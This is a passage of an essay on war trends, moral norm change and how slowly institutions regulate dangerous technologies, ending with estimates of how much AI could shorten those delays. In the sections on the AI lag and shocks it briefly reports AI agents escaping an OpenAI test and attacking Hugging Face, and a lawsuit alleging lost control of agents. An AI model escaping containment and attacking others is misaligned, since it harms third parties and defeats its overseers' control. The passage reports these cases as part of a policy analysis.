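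Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes each extra person adds equally to the violence, wherever they live. If Canada's population doubled, we would not expect a war in Yemen to become deadlier. He knows of little evidence that the sizes of wars rise in proportion to population.

Deaths per person are still worth measuring. Spagat and colleagues point out that India had more than 12 times as many homicides as El Salvador in 2018, but its homicide rate was less than a sixteenth of El Salvador's. Someone deciding where it is safer to live needs the rate. In the same way, war deaths per person measure the danger to a randomly chosen person, while total deaths are a better guide to how much people fight.

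The share of people killed probably matters more for the survival of civilisation than the number killed. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, for example, is the death of 15% of the world's population. On Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate, the Second World War killed 73 million people, including civilians, or about 3%. The only conflict in their data above 15% is the Three Kingdoms period in third-century China, at 19%, but that figure covers decades of fighting. Estimates of ancient Chinese death tolls are also doubtful because they often rely on tax censuses. A census can show a fall in population simply because fewer officials were left to count people.

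### Was there a turning point?

Measured trends in violence also depend on which wars are counted. Spagat and colleagues criticise the Correlates of War list of interstate wars because, for the nineteenth century, it includes only wars between states that Britain or France recognised. As a result, it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, despite the colonial fighting there. It also begins too late to include the Napoleonic Wars. These gaps make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was, which makes any later improvement harder to see.

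Project Mars, a newer database, lists 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. It counts wars in which organised forces fought direct battles that killed at least 500 people, whether or not the forces belonged to recognised states. Up to 1950, these wars started at a rate of 1.34 a year. At that rate, about 82 would have started from 1951 to 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few would be less than 1 in 10,000.

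The evidence of a slowdown is weaker for larger wars. Spagat and colleagues' method predicts about 40 wars after 1950 with more battle deaths than the median of about 4,200, and there were 28. The probability of that happening by chance is a little over 3%. They find no good evidence of a slowdown in the largest quarter of wars, although their test would probably miss a moderate one.

Using the lower estimates of battle deaths, wars with more than 100,000 deaths began about once every 15 years both before and after 1950, with ten in the first 151 years and four in the next 61. With so few wars, the true rate could have halved or doubled without anyone being able to tell. When Spagat and colleagues divide deaths by world population, they find strong evidence of a decline even among very large wars. An earlier study by Spagat and Van Weezel found a downward shift from 1950 only when it adjusted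 for population.

Battle deaths are an imperfect measure of how much people fight, because military medicine has improved. A wound that killed a soldier in 1850 may not kill one now, so deaths could fall even if armies fought just as hard. Spagat and colleagues reply that saving lives is part of the decline. That is reasonable if the question is how many people war kills, but it doesn't show that governments or soldiers have become less willing to fight. Spagat and colleagues add that battle deaths leave out disease, which killed more American soldiers than the enemy did in every war before the Second World War.

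Céline Cunen and Nils Lid Hjort, statisticians at the University of Oslo, looked for a turning point in the sizes of wars without assuming that it came in 1945. Their method tries each possible year, allows war sizes to follow different distributions before and after it, and measures how well each split fits the data. In January 2018 they reported that the clearest change among the 51 largest wars came in 1965, during the Vietnam War. Cunen told the Peace Research Institute Oslo that the result was not "bomb-proof".

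The published study, *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020), used all 95 interstate wars and moved the most likely turning point to 1950. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) lists 1939 and 1965 as other likely candidates. When it added a count of how often books used the word "anti-war", the best estimate moved back to 1965. That calculation makes the strong assumption that writing about war changed at the same moment as deaths in war.

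Nygård told the University of Oslo's research magazine, Apollon, that wars since the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as earlier ones. Cunen said the world could already be called more peaceful. Clauset uses the same database but disagrees, partly because his main test concerns large wars, whereas the Oslo researchers examine wars of every size. Both sides could be right if small and medium-sized wars have become less deadly while the risk of the very largest remains uncertain.

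Mathematicians at the University of York found more than one turning point. They identified 1910 to 1950 as exceptionally bloody, followed by a further shift towards peace in the early 1990s. *Pi-Change* (2026) also supports the long peace, but its algorithm was set to look for changes around 1914 and 1939. Since it uses Correlates of War data too, it adds little independent evidence.

There is also a historical case for 1950. Spagat and colleagues argue that the great powers learned from the Korean War to limit their wars. North Korea tried to conquer the South, and the American-led forces then tried to conquer the North. Both attempts failed, with enormous losses. Before the war, American leaders had hardly considered fighting a limited war. Afterwards the two superpowers continued to arm themselves and support opposing sides around the world, but they managed their rivalry more carefully.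 The growing taboo against using nuclear weapons may have helped. On this account, leaders became better at keeping wars small but did not necessarily become more peaceful.

### How wars become large

In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), Clauset, Walter and colleagues examine whether leaders can keep wars small. A war could become large because it starts with intense fighting, lasts a long time or escalates. They tested these possibilities with yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. For each year of a war, they calculated an escalation factor, the next year's deaths divided by that year's. A factor of 2 means that deaths doubled, and 0.5 means that they halved.

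Large wars became large by escalating. They were not unusually long, and most did not start with especially intense fighting. Each further year of war carried about a 10% risk that deaths would roughly double, and about a 1% risk that they would rise tenfold or more. A large increase was about as likely as an equally large decrease. This is surprising because one theory of war predicts that fighting will die down as each side learns how strong the other is.

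Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to become less intense, but large wars between states did not. Clauset and colleagues suggest that rebels run out of recruits and money sooner than governments, which can tax and conscript people, and that allies can join wars between states. In 1914, for example, alliances turned a crisis between Austria-Hungary and Serbia into a war across most of Europe.

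This finding counts against the idea that states have reliably learned to limit their wars, but the evidence is thin. Only 18 wars between states lasted long enough to provide any escalation factors, so Clauset and colleagues borrowed factors from civil wars to explain the sizes of wars since 1823. They made the first year of fighting 20 times as deadly and allowed two rounds of escalation a year. The resulting sizes match the historical ones well, but the researchers chose these adjustments partly to produce such a match. The comparison with a model without escalation is more convincing, because that model produces too few very large wars.

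If wars become large through escalation, a ceasefire line or a direct telephone link between leaders could reduce the risk of a large war even if the number of wars stayed the same. In the three-rate model, such measures would raise r.

### The record up to 2025

Most of these studies end in 2011 or earlier, and the world has become more violent since then. *UCDP*, a June 2026 release from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, counts 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen conflicts each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths in 2025, the most since 1992.

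Uppsala's total of about 244,600 deaths covers all organised violence, not only war between armies. It excludes ordinary murders and deaths from hunger and disease. About 76,500 people died in deliberate attacks on civilians, largely because of massacres around the city of El Fasher in Sudan. About 14,500 died in fighting between groups such as drug cartels. The remaining deaths, roughly 153,600, occurred in the 65 conflicts involving states, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) gives a slightly higher total, more than 255,000, from the same database.

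The number of conflicts is a poor guide to their size. Israel was a party to several at once, as DW notes, and the conflict between India and Pakistan counts as one of the eight between states, just as the war in Ukraine does. The war in Ukraine is large by Clauset's standard, since it killed more than three times his threshold of 26,625 in 2025 alone. One such war does not disprove the long peace, because he counted five between 1940 and 2003. But the recent rise in wars between states creates more chances for the long peace to end, particularly if such wars do not tend to de-escalate as they grow.

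### Murder rates and world wars

Homicide killed about twice as many people in 2021 as organised violence did in 2025, one of the deadliest years for organised violence since 1994. A large fall in homicide would therefore save many lives, and governments could measure it. In a country with 1,000 murders a year, chance alone typically moves the number up or down by about 30, so the authorities would notice within a year if the risk of murder halved.

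They could not notice a similar change in the risk of a world war. Clauset's estimate of 43% per century is about 0.56% a year. If that risk has not changed, the chance of getting through the 80 years after 1945 without a war as large as the Second World War was about 64%. If the risk halved in 1945, it was about 80%. Someone who started with even odds that the risk had halved should now put the probability at only about 56%. Years without nuclear war are hard to interpret for the same reason.

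The decline in homicide doesn't show that war has become less likely, because homicide rates mostly reflect how ordinary young men behave towards each other, whereas a few leaders decide whether to start or expand a war. Britain and Germany went to war with each other in 1914, when both had homicide rates of around 1 or 2 per 100,000 after centuries of decline.

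## How moral norms change, and how quickly

A country's moral norms are the rules its people expect each other to follow in how they treat others. In the century before 1914, Britain gave up slavery, duelling and public hanging, but it still went to war that year. Whether moral change can outpace destructive capability depends on how fast norms change and on whether those norms affect the risk of catastrophe.

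### Progress or drift

Not every change for the better is progress. In *Moral Progress*, Musschenga and Meynen (2021) give the example of an architect who improves a design by altering it at random. They would not call this progress, because they think the better state has to grow out of the earlier one rather than arrive by luck. If Parliament had ended slavery only because the price of sugar fell, the slaves would have been just as free, but the change would have been closer to drift than to progress.

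Anyone who calls a change better also needs a standard. Moral realists think there are moral truths that hold whatever people believe, and that progress consists in discovering them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, the philosopher Michael Huemer supports this view by pointing to the sharp declines in slavery, torture, capital punishment and colonialism. He thinks the best explanation for such a coherent shift is that liberal values are true. The main objection is that growing wealth, or the power of the countries that changed first, could explain the shift just as well. If people were discovering the truth, we might also expect countries to agree more over time, but on several moral questions they now agree less. Realists reply that people can disagree for centuries about a question that has a right answer. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer accepts that there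 is moral progress but argues that realism cannot account for it.

Philip Kitcher explains moral progress without moral truths of this kind. He sees morality as a social technology that early humans developed because groups did badly when members ignored each other's wishes. Progress means solving such problems, so a society can make progress without moving toward a fixed goal. A situation may be a problem if someone resents it, and a solution is justified if everyone affected would accept it in an ideal conversation, with full information and sympathy for each other. But slave owners resented abolition, just as slaves resented slavery. Kitcher's ideal conversation would require owners to sympathise with their slaves, but that requirement already assumes that slaves' interests count, which many owners denied.

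In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) avoid the question of moral truth in a different way. They define moral regret as the loss that comes from judging with limited time, information and reasoning power, and moral progress as a reduction in that loss. However, calculating regret requires choosing a moral objective first, and they deliberately do not recommend one.

These disputes matter less for preventing catastrophe than for most moral questions, because by almost any standard it is an improvement if fewer people are willing to kill millions.

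### What makes norms change

Argument alone often changes little. The philosopher Anthony Appiah points out that many people in Britain and China thought the slave trade and footbinding were wrong long before either practice ended. People also use reasoning to defend what they already believe. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell think argument works best when it exposes an inconsistency between a person's judgements and feelings, and that this usually takes a long time. For example, a father who likes his son's boyfriend may find it increasingly hard to keep calling the relationship wrong.

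Appiah thinks that honour moved people to change when argument alone did not. Chinese reformers campaigned against footbinding partly because they felt it made their country look ridiculous abroad. But honour also sustained duelling, and it can make a government reluctant to back down in a crisis.

Interests can also change norms. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell cite experiments in which one person offers a stranger a share of a sum of money, and if the stranger rejects the offer, both get nothing. People from societies with developed markets tended to offer fairer shares. One explanation is that people who regularly trade with strangers gain from a reputation for fairness, and over time fairness becomes a norm.

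Some norms can collapse quickly because people follow them mainly to meet each other's expectations. Many Chinese parents bound their daughters' feet because they feared nobody would marry the girls otherwise. Reformers therefore organised families to promise not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In Tinghsien, a rural county south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 94% in 1899 to practically zero in 1919.

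Whether a norm collapses can depend on very few people. Imagine 100 families, one of which will give up footbinding whatever the others do. Another will stop once one family has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 will stop, one after another. But if the family that was waiting for one other decides to wait for two, only one family ever stops. Average opinion has hardly changed, so an opinion poll would give almost no warning of which outcome to expect. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same arithmetic in 1978 to explain riots.

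In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a similar process among states, which they called a norm cascade. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. Once about a third of states have adopted it, many others follow quickly, largely for the sake of their reputation, and eventually officials take the norm for granted. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, which shows that a cascade can miss the states that matter most.

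Norms can change through generational replacement, as older people die and younger people with different views take their place, without anyone changing their mind. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* gives the example of banning communist books from American public libraries. Support for a ban fell from 42% of Americans in 1972 to about a quarter in 2019, or less than 0.4 percentage points a year, although views within each generation barely changed. New technology can't speed up this process much. If AI compressed a century of invention into a decade, only about a tenth as much generational replacement would happen between one invention and the next.

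### Security and threat

Buchanan and Powell think people tend to develop an exclusive morality, which restricts serious moral concern to their own group, when they see signs of threat from outsiders, such as violence, infectious disease or competition for scarce resources. Where those signs are weak, people can develop an inclusive morality, which extends concern to strangers and even to animals. Buchanan and Powell compare this to the way some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemicals from predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows the fleas down and uses energy, so those in safe water do better without it.

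Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good because they expect it to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. Security makes it possible but does not guarantee it. People also need reasons to cooperate with strangers, such as trade, and cultural innovations, such as better moral concepts. Persson and Savulescu hold that evolution left people with a moral psychology too narrow for the modern world, whereas Buchanan and Powell hold that it gave people the capacity for both inclusive and exclusive morality.

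Buchanan and Powell's evidence includes a strong correlation across cultures between infectious disease and hostility to outsiders. However, countries with more disease also tend to be poorer and have weaker institutions, so the correlation does not show that disease causes the hostility. Norms can also outlast the conditions that produced them. They cite the honour culture of the American South, which some researchers trace to livestock herders who had no effective police and had to deter thieves themselves. Sauer argues in *Butchering Benevolence* that Buchanan and Powell's theory still concedes too much to those who think evolution severely limits moral progress.

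Even an imagined threat can make people less inclusive. For early humans, trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while avoiding a harmless one meant only a lost opportunity. Buchanan and Powell argue that evolution therefore favoured too much suspicion over too little, and that political leaders can exploit this. A manual for teachers in Nazi Germany instructed them to teach the Golden Rule as applying only to "racial comrades". Suspicion can also become self-fulfilling, because one group's defensive measures frighten the other into taking its own.

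If the theory is right, rising destructive capability may slow moral change. People who know that a rival state could destroy their cities, or that a stranger could release a deadly virus, have good reason to feel threatened. In the three-rate model, m would then fall as the hazard rate rose.

An invented example shows why this could be serious. Suppose the hazard would fall by 1% a year if nobody felt threatened, and each 0.1 percentage points of yearly hazard slows that decline by 0.5 percentage points. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, the hazard still falls by 0.5% a year. At 0.2%, it stays the same. A single shock, such as a new weapon, that raised the hazard from 0.1% to 0.3% would turn the decline into a rise of 0.5% a year, and the rise would then accelerate.

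The landmine treaty is a recent example of a norm weakening under threat. Five countries that border Russia, including Poland and Finland, have withdrawn from it, citing the danger from Russia. Their withdrawals weakened the norm whether or not they were right about the danger.

Danger can also encourage moral change, particularly when people share it. Buchanan and Powell's theory concerns threats from other groups, whereas the Russell-Einstein Manifesto presented the hydrogen bomb as a threat to everyone. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, three years after the deadliest war in history ended. The effect of a new danger on moral change may therefore depend largely on whether people blame it on an enemy or see it as a common problem.

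### Abolition, 1787 to 1888

The abolition of slavery is probably the most familiar example of moral progress, and it took about a century.

| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1787 | Campaigners in London found a society to abolish the slave trade |
| 1791 | Slaves revolt in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, which becomes independent as Haiti in 1804 |
| 1807 | Britain and the United States pass laws against the Atlantic slave trade |
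| 1833 | Parliament votes to end slavery in most of the British Empire |
| 1848 | France abolishes slavery in its colonies for the second time |
| 1865 | The United States abolishes slavery after the Civil War |
| 1886 | Spain ends slavery in Cuba |
| 1888 | Brazil abolishes slavery |

British opinion moved faster than these dates suggest. About a fifth of British men over 15 signed petitions against slavery in 1833, less than fifty years after the campaign began. But the number of slaves in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, and ships carried roughly 3 million more Africans across the Atlantic after Britain banned its slave trade in 1807.

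Historians have long argued about whether moral change caused abolition. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain abolished slavery because it was becoming less profitable. Seymour Drescher's research, as summarised in The New York Review of Books, counts strongly against this. Trade with the British West Indies grew sharply in the late eighteenth century and did not begin its long decline until well after Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. A weaker economic explanation is still possible, since slavery could be profitable for plantation owners without being necessary for British industry. That would help explain why Parliament was able to defeat the owners, but not why so many people wanted abolition.

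In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Columbia University historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains why the campaign against slavery began in the late 1780s and not earlier. He argues that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the political and moral setting for it. William MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue that abolition might not have happened if people had acted differently. HistPhil (2023) notes that almost all recent scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. Brown goes further. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, he thinks a world where slavery was still widespread in 2023 is not so far-fetched.

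The case that the British campaign was contingent is stronger than the case that the end of slavery was. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780, and Denmark passed a law against its slave trade in 1792. Without the London campaigners, somebody else might have started a similar movement later. But the same Quaker networks and books influenced several of these efforts, so we can't treat them as independent or use them to estimate how often abolition would happen if history ran again.

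Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill gives too much credit to moral campaigners and too little to revolts, wars and payments to slave owners. The timeline supports this objection. Haiti's slaves freed themselves by force, the United States ended slavery only after a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers, and Britain paid owners £20 million, about 40% of its government's yearly spending. Moral change helped bring about some of these events, but on its own it led few owners to free their slaves.

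The gains were also reversible. France first abolished slavery in 1794, and Napoleon restored it eight years later. During the Second World War, Nazi Germany made more than 12 million foreigners do forced labour.

### Same-sex marriage since the 1990s

Attitudes to same-sex marriage changed much faster. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, reports that 11.6% of Americans approved of it in 1988 and 59.2% in 2016. He compared 483 attitudes in the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans many of the same questions since 1972. The average attitude changed by 0.34 percentage points a year, and approval of same-sex marriage by 1.76. No other attitude in the survey changed by as much in total. The law also changed quickly. The Netherlands became the first country to allow same-sex marriage in 2001, and the US Supreme Court required every state to allow it in 2015.

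Most of this change came from people changing their minds. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, studied a related question from the same survey, whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. The share who answered "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. They estimated how acceptance varied with survey year among people born at the same time, and with birth year among people interviewed at the same time. If being born a year later adds half a percentage point to acceptance, and the average birth year rises by 16 years, generational replacement contributes 8 points.

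| Period | Change within generations | Generational replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 points | +4.8 points |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 points | +8.2 points |

Until 1991 the two effects cancelled out, so the greater acceptance among younger generations did not show in the overall figures. Change within generations then accounted for 57% of the observed rise from 1991 to 2002, and 79% from 2002 to 2018. The two effects do not add up exactly to the observed change, because the method fits straight lines to the data. The survey had different respondents each time, so it cannot directly show individuals changing their minds. It also cannot fully separate the effects of growing older from those of living through a particular period.

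Rosenfeld emphasises two causes. One is Bill Clinton's support for gay rights in his 1992 presidential campaign. The share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77% in 1991 to 66% in 1993, and opinion shifted in every generation. The other is that more Americans learned that a friend or relative was gay. *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*, from The Society Pages, describes a 2013 Pew poll in which about a third of those who had changed their minds on same-sex marriage said it was because they knew someone gay.

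The effect of contact is hard to measure. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (2021) points out that gay people may come out mainly to those they expect to be accepting, which would make contact look more persuasive than it is. Contact may also have been unusually effective in this case. Rosenfeld notes that people often get to know a gay friend or colleague before they learn that the person is gay, so prejudice is less likely to prevent the relationship. This would seldom happen with a foreigner or someone of another race.

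Support for same-sex marriage has stopped rising, at least for now. Gallup, which uses a different question, found support at 27% in 1996, 71% in 2022 and 2023, and 69% in 2024. By May 2026 it was 65%, according to *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026). Most of the fall was among Republicans, only 37% of whom were in favour. Each poll has a margin of error of 4 points, so the fall from 71% to 65% is only slightly larger than chance could easily explain. But *Sexual morality* (Downey) reports a similar change in the General Social Survey, where opposition to same-sex relations fell by almost 50 points in thirty years and has risen a little since 2020.

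### Countries moving apart

Moral norms have changed differently across countries. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024) describes research by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, who compared answers to 40 questions about values in surveys of more than 400,000 people in 76 countries from 1981 to 2022. Countries grew further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. They diverged most on whether homosexuality is justifiable, where the variation between countries more than doubled. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

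Wealth does not fully explain why values have diverged between countries. Incomes grew by similar amounts in Hong Kong and Canada between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. The importance people gave to teaching children hard work fell in Canada and rose in Hong Kong. Countries in the same region also became more alike in their values, and the worldwide divergence has slowed.

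Values in different countries can diverge even while moving in the same direction. *Cultures and Persons* describes work by the political scientist Christian Welzel, who found that emancipative values, which favour personal freedom and equal opportunity, rose in almost every country he studied, but at different speeds. If support for a freedom rises from 30% to 70% in one country and from 20% to 30% in another, the gap between them grows from 10 points to 40.

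The gap may still matter for war. In *Clashing Values*, Akaliyski and Welzel (2020) found that emancipative values in Europe had diverged along the continent's new geopolitical divide. Rival governments might find it harder to trust each other as their societies grow less alike, even if both are becoming more tolerant. But rivalry could also be driving the values apart, since a government that presents tolerance as a foreign idea gives its citizens a patriotic reason to reject it.

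### Whether the motives for catastrophe changed

Abolition gives some reason to hope that societies will accept costly restraint. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. That is a larger sacrifice than Bostrom guessed many people would make to avoid contributing to a disaster. However, Parliament imposed the cost on everyone, which removed the temptation to leave the sacrifice to others.

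Accepting same-sex marriage required no sacrifice from most people, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat an enemy. In July 2015, a month after the Supreme Court's ruling, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. Nearly 60% said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 2 million Iranian civilians if it avoided an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. About the same share supported same-sex marriage at the time. These answers suggest that moral concern can widen a great deal at home without extending to foreigners in wartime. They do not show what a president would do, however, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

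The speed of these changes is not very reassuring either. On Rosenfeld's figures, the share of Americans who did not approve of same-sex marriage fell by about 2.8% a year between 1988 and 2016, which is slower than the spread of nuclear weapons to new states before 2006. This was also an exceptionally fast change in a widespread attitude, whereas the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy civilisation, is a tiny minority that social approval may hardly affect. If one adult in a million belonged to this group, a poll of 1,000 people would have a 99.9% chance of missing all of them, so surveys like these would not detect even a large change in their number.

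## How institutions respond to dangerous technology, and which delays AI could shorten

Institutions can restrain people whose morals have not improved, but somebody has to create those institutions first. After the first clear sign of danger, governments took 13 years to agree on limits for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, 23 years to agree on the main treaty on nuclear weapons, and 78 years to agree on a full ban on chemical weapons. AI could shorten such delays when people are waiting for analysis or a workable draft, but it can do much less about the wait for an election or for a rival to become trustworthy.

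### Five dangers and their rules

Each lag in the table runs from the first clear evidence of danger to the date the main treaty opened for signature. AI has no such treaty yet, so its lag is still growing.

| Danger | Lag | What triggered action | What people enforced | What has since weakened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | 23 years, from Hiroshima (1945) to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The Cuban missile crisis; French and Chinese tests | Inspections in states without the bomb | North Korea left in 2003; the last US–Russian limits expired in 2026 |
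| Biological weapons | 32 years, from Japanese plague attacks in China (1940) to the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | America's decision in 1969 to give up its own | Very little, because the treaty has no inspectors | The Soviet Union cheated for about two decades; talks on inspections failed in 2001 |
| Chemical weapons | 78 years, from the gas attack at Ypres (1915) to the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Iraqi gas attacks in the 1980s; the end of the Cold War | Inspections, and destruction of all declared stocks by 2023 | Syria used gas after joining in 2013 |
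| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 13 years, from the first scientific warning (1974) to the Montreal Protocol (1987) | The ozone hole, reported in 1985 | A phase-out of about 99% of the chemicals | Illegal production in eastern China, which scientists detected in 2018 and which has since mostly stopped |
| AI | 4 years so far, from the release of ChatGPT (2022) | ChatGPT; AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026 | EU and US state laws | The European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay some EU rules |

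These dates involve some judgement. Governments banned the use of gas in war in 1925, only ten years after Ypres, but they remained free to make and store it. Measuring to the date each treaty took legal effect would add two to four years to every lag. The table also leaves out dangers on which governments never agreed, so it probably makes institutions look faster than they are.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons while they negotiated disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have it.

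Limits on the largest arsenals have not lasted as well. New START, the last treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped during the covid pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two countries without any treaty limits on those weapons.

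A treaty can do very little without inspections. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. If a rule must include inspections to count as working, the lag for biological weapons is 86 years and still growing.

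Ozone was the easiest case. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they expected substitutes to become available. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join, which made staying out costly. Its members can also vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without asking every parliament to ratify the change. They have done so several times, which helped turn a fairly weak treaty into a strong one.

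Governments have passed AI laws quickly but have not agreed on how capable AI should be allowed to become. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. According to Fortune (2026), Washington policymakers have been pushing for regulation or putting it off since ChatGPT came out. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026) was still discussing a leaked draft bill from Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and doubted that the bill was better than nothing, given how much state law it would override.

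Courts can sometimes act without waiting for a new law. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had lost control of AI agents at least 80 times in testing.

### Shocks and the nuclear taboo

Institutions can move quickly after a fright. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between them. In August 1963 they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests, after years of fruitless talks. Diplomats had discussed both ideas before the crisis, but the governments became willing to adopt them only afterward.

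A single company can respond even faster. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The incident prompted OpenAI to pause some development of its leading models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also cites preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. This second reason is more encouraging because it came from a test rather than an accident. But OpenAI could pause on its own, while a treaty requires agreement between governments that distrust each other.

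Governments have also learned restraint without a treaty. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although no nuclear-armed state has joined a treaty that forbids it. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using such weapons is unthinkable rather than just unwise.

The taboo on using nuclear weapons took time to develop. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. In 1953 Eisenhower's government still discussed using nuclear weapons in Korea, and his secretary of state wanted to break down the distinction between atomic and ordinary bombs. But in 1968, when the American commander in Vietnam set up a small group to study using nuclear weapons near a besieged base, his superiors told him to stop.

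Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain restraint towards North Vietnam, which had no nuclear weapons, though it had nuclear-armed friends. American officials also had practical reasons to hold back, because nuclear weapons were of little use against scattered troops in a jungle. Luck may also explain part of the record of non-use. Sagan and Valentino's survey about an imaginary war with Iran suggests that the public holds the nuclear taboo only weakly, so the taboo may depend mostly on the officials who plan wars and advise leaders.

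A taboo has some advantages over a treaty, since it needs no ratification or inspectors. But nobody can measure its strength until a leader is tempted to break it, and a single use of the prohibited technology might destroy it. Like other norms, it would also do little to restrain what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves.

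### The steps that take the time

The lag between a danger and a working rule contains at least six kinds of work:

1. noticing the danger
2. understanding it
3. agreeing on what to do
4. ratifying the agreement
5. building the means to enforce it
6. earning trust that others are complying.

AI could probably shorten the delay in noticing a danger more than any other delay. An American satellite had recorded unusually low ozone over Antarctica before British scientists reported the hole in 1985, but the software flagged the readings as possible errors and researchers had not finished checking them. An AI system that investigated every odd reading immediately might have shortened that delay.

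Understanding a danger is also largely cognitive work, although some evidence can't be gathered early. To find out what was destroying the ozone, scientists had to fly instruments into the ozone hole during the Antarctic spring. AI could have helped them analyse the measurements, but they would still have had to wait for spring to take them. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while those flights were still going on, without waiting for complete understanding.

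AI could shorten only part of the delay in reaching agreement. It could draft clauses, search for packages that leave each side better off, and help citizens' assemblies and similar bodies work out what the public would accept. But negotiators often already know what is blocking them. One major obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty was an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. Once the United States dropped the plan, the two sides produced a joint text within about two years.

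More analysis would barely help some treaties that are stuck at ratification. Governments finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and its worldwide network of monitoring stations has detected every North Korean nuclear test. The treaty still has no legal force because it needs ratification from all 44 named states and lacks it from nine, including the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

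Enforcement requires both paperwork and physical work. Software can search trade records for suspicious purchases, but people still have to train inspectors and get them into the sites they need to inspect. After the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, countries took 26 years to destroy their declared stockpiles, largely because they had to build plants that could do it safely.

Trust usually grows with each inspection that finds nothing wrong. If inspectors had a 20% chance each year of catching a country that cheats, a cheating country would have an 11% chance of going undetected for ten years. With a 50% chance each year, three years of inspections would provide almost the same reassurance. Better detection, perhaps with help from AI, could therefore shorten even this step, if both sides trust the inspectors' tools.

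### Why a tenfold speed-up may only double the pace

Suppose half of the 23 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty consisted of work that AI could do ten times as fast. That half would take 1.15 years instead of 11.5. The other half would still take 11.5 years, so the whole lag would be about 12.7 years, a speed-up of only 1.8. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then

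new lag = old lag × (1 − p + p/s).

Computer scientists use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Even if AI did its half instantly, the lag would still be 11.5 years.

If technology advanced ten times as fast, as in the century-in-a-decade argument, those 12.7 years would contain about 127 years of progress at the old rate, compared with 23 years in the original lag.

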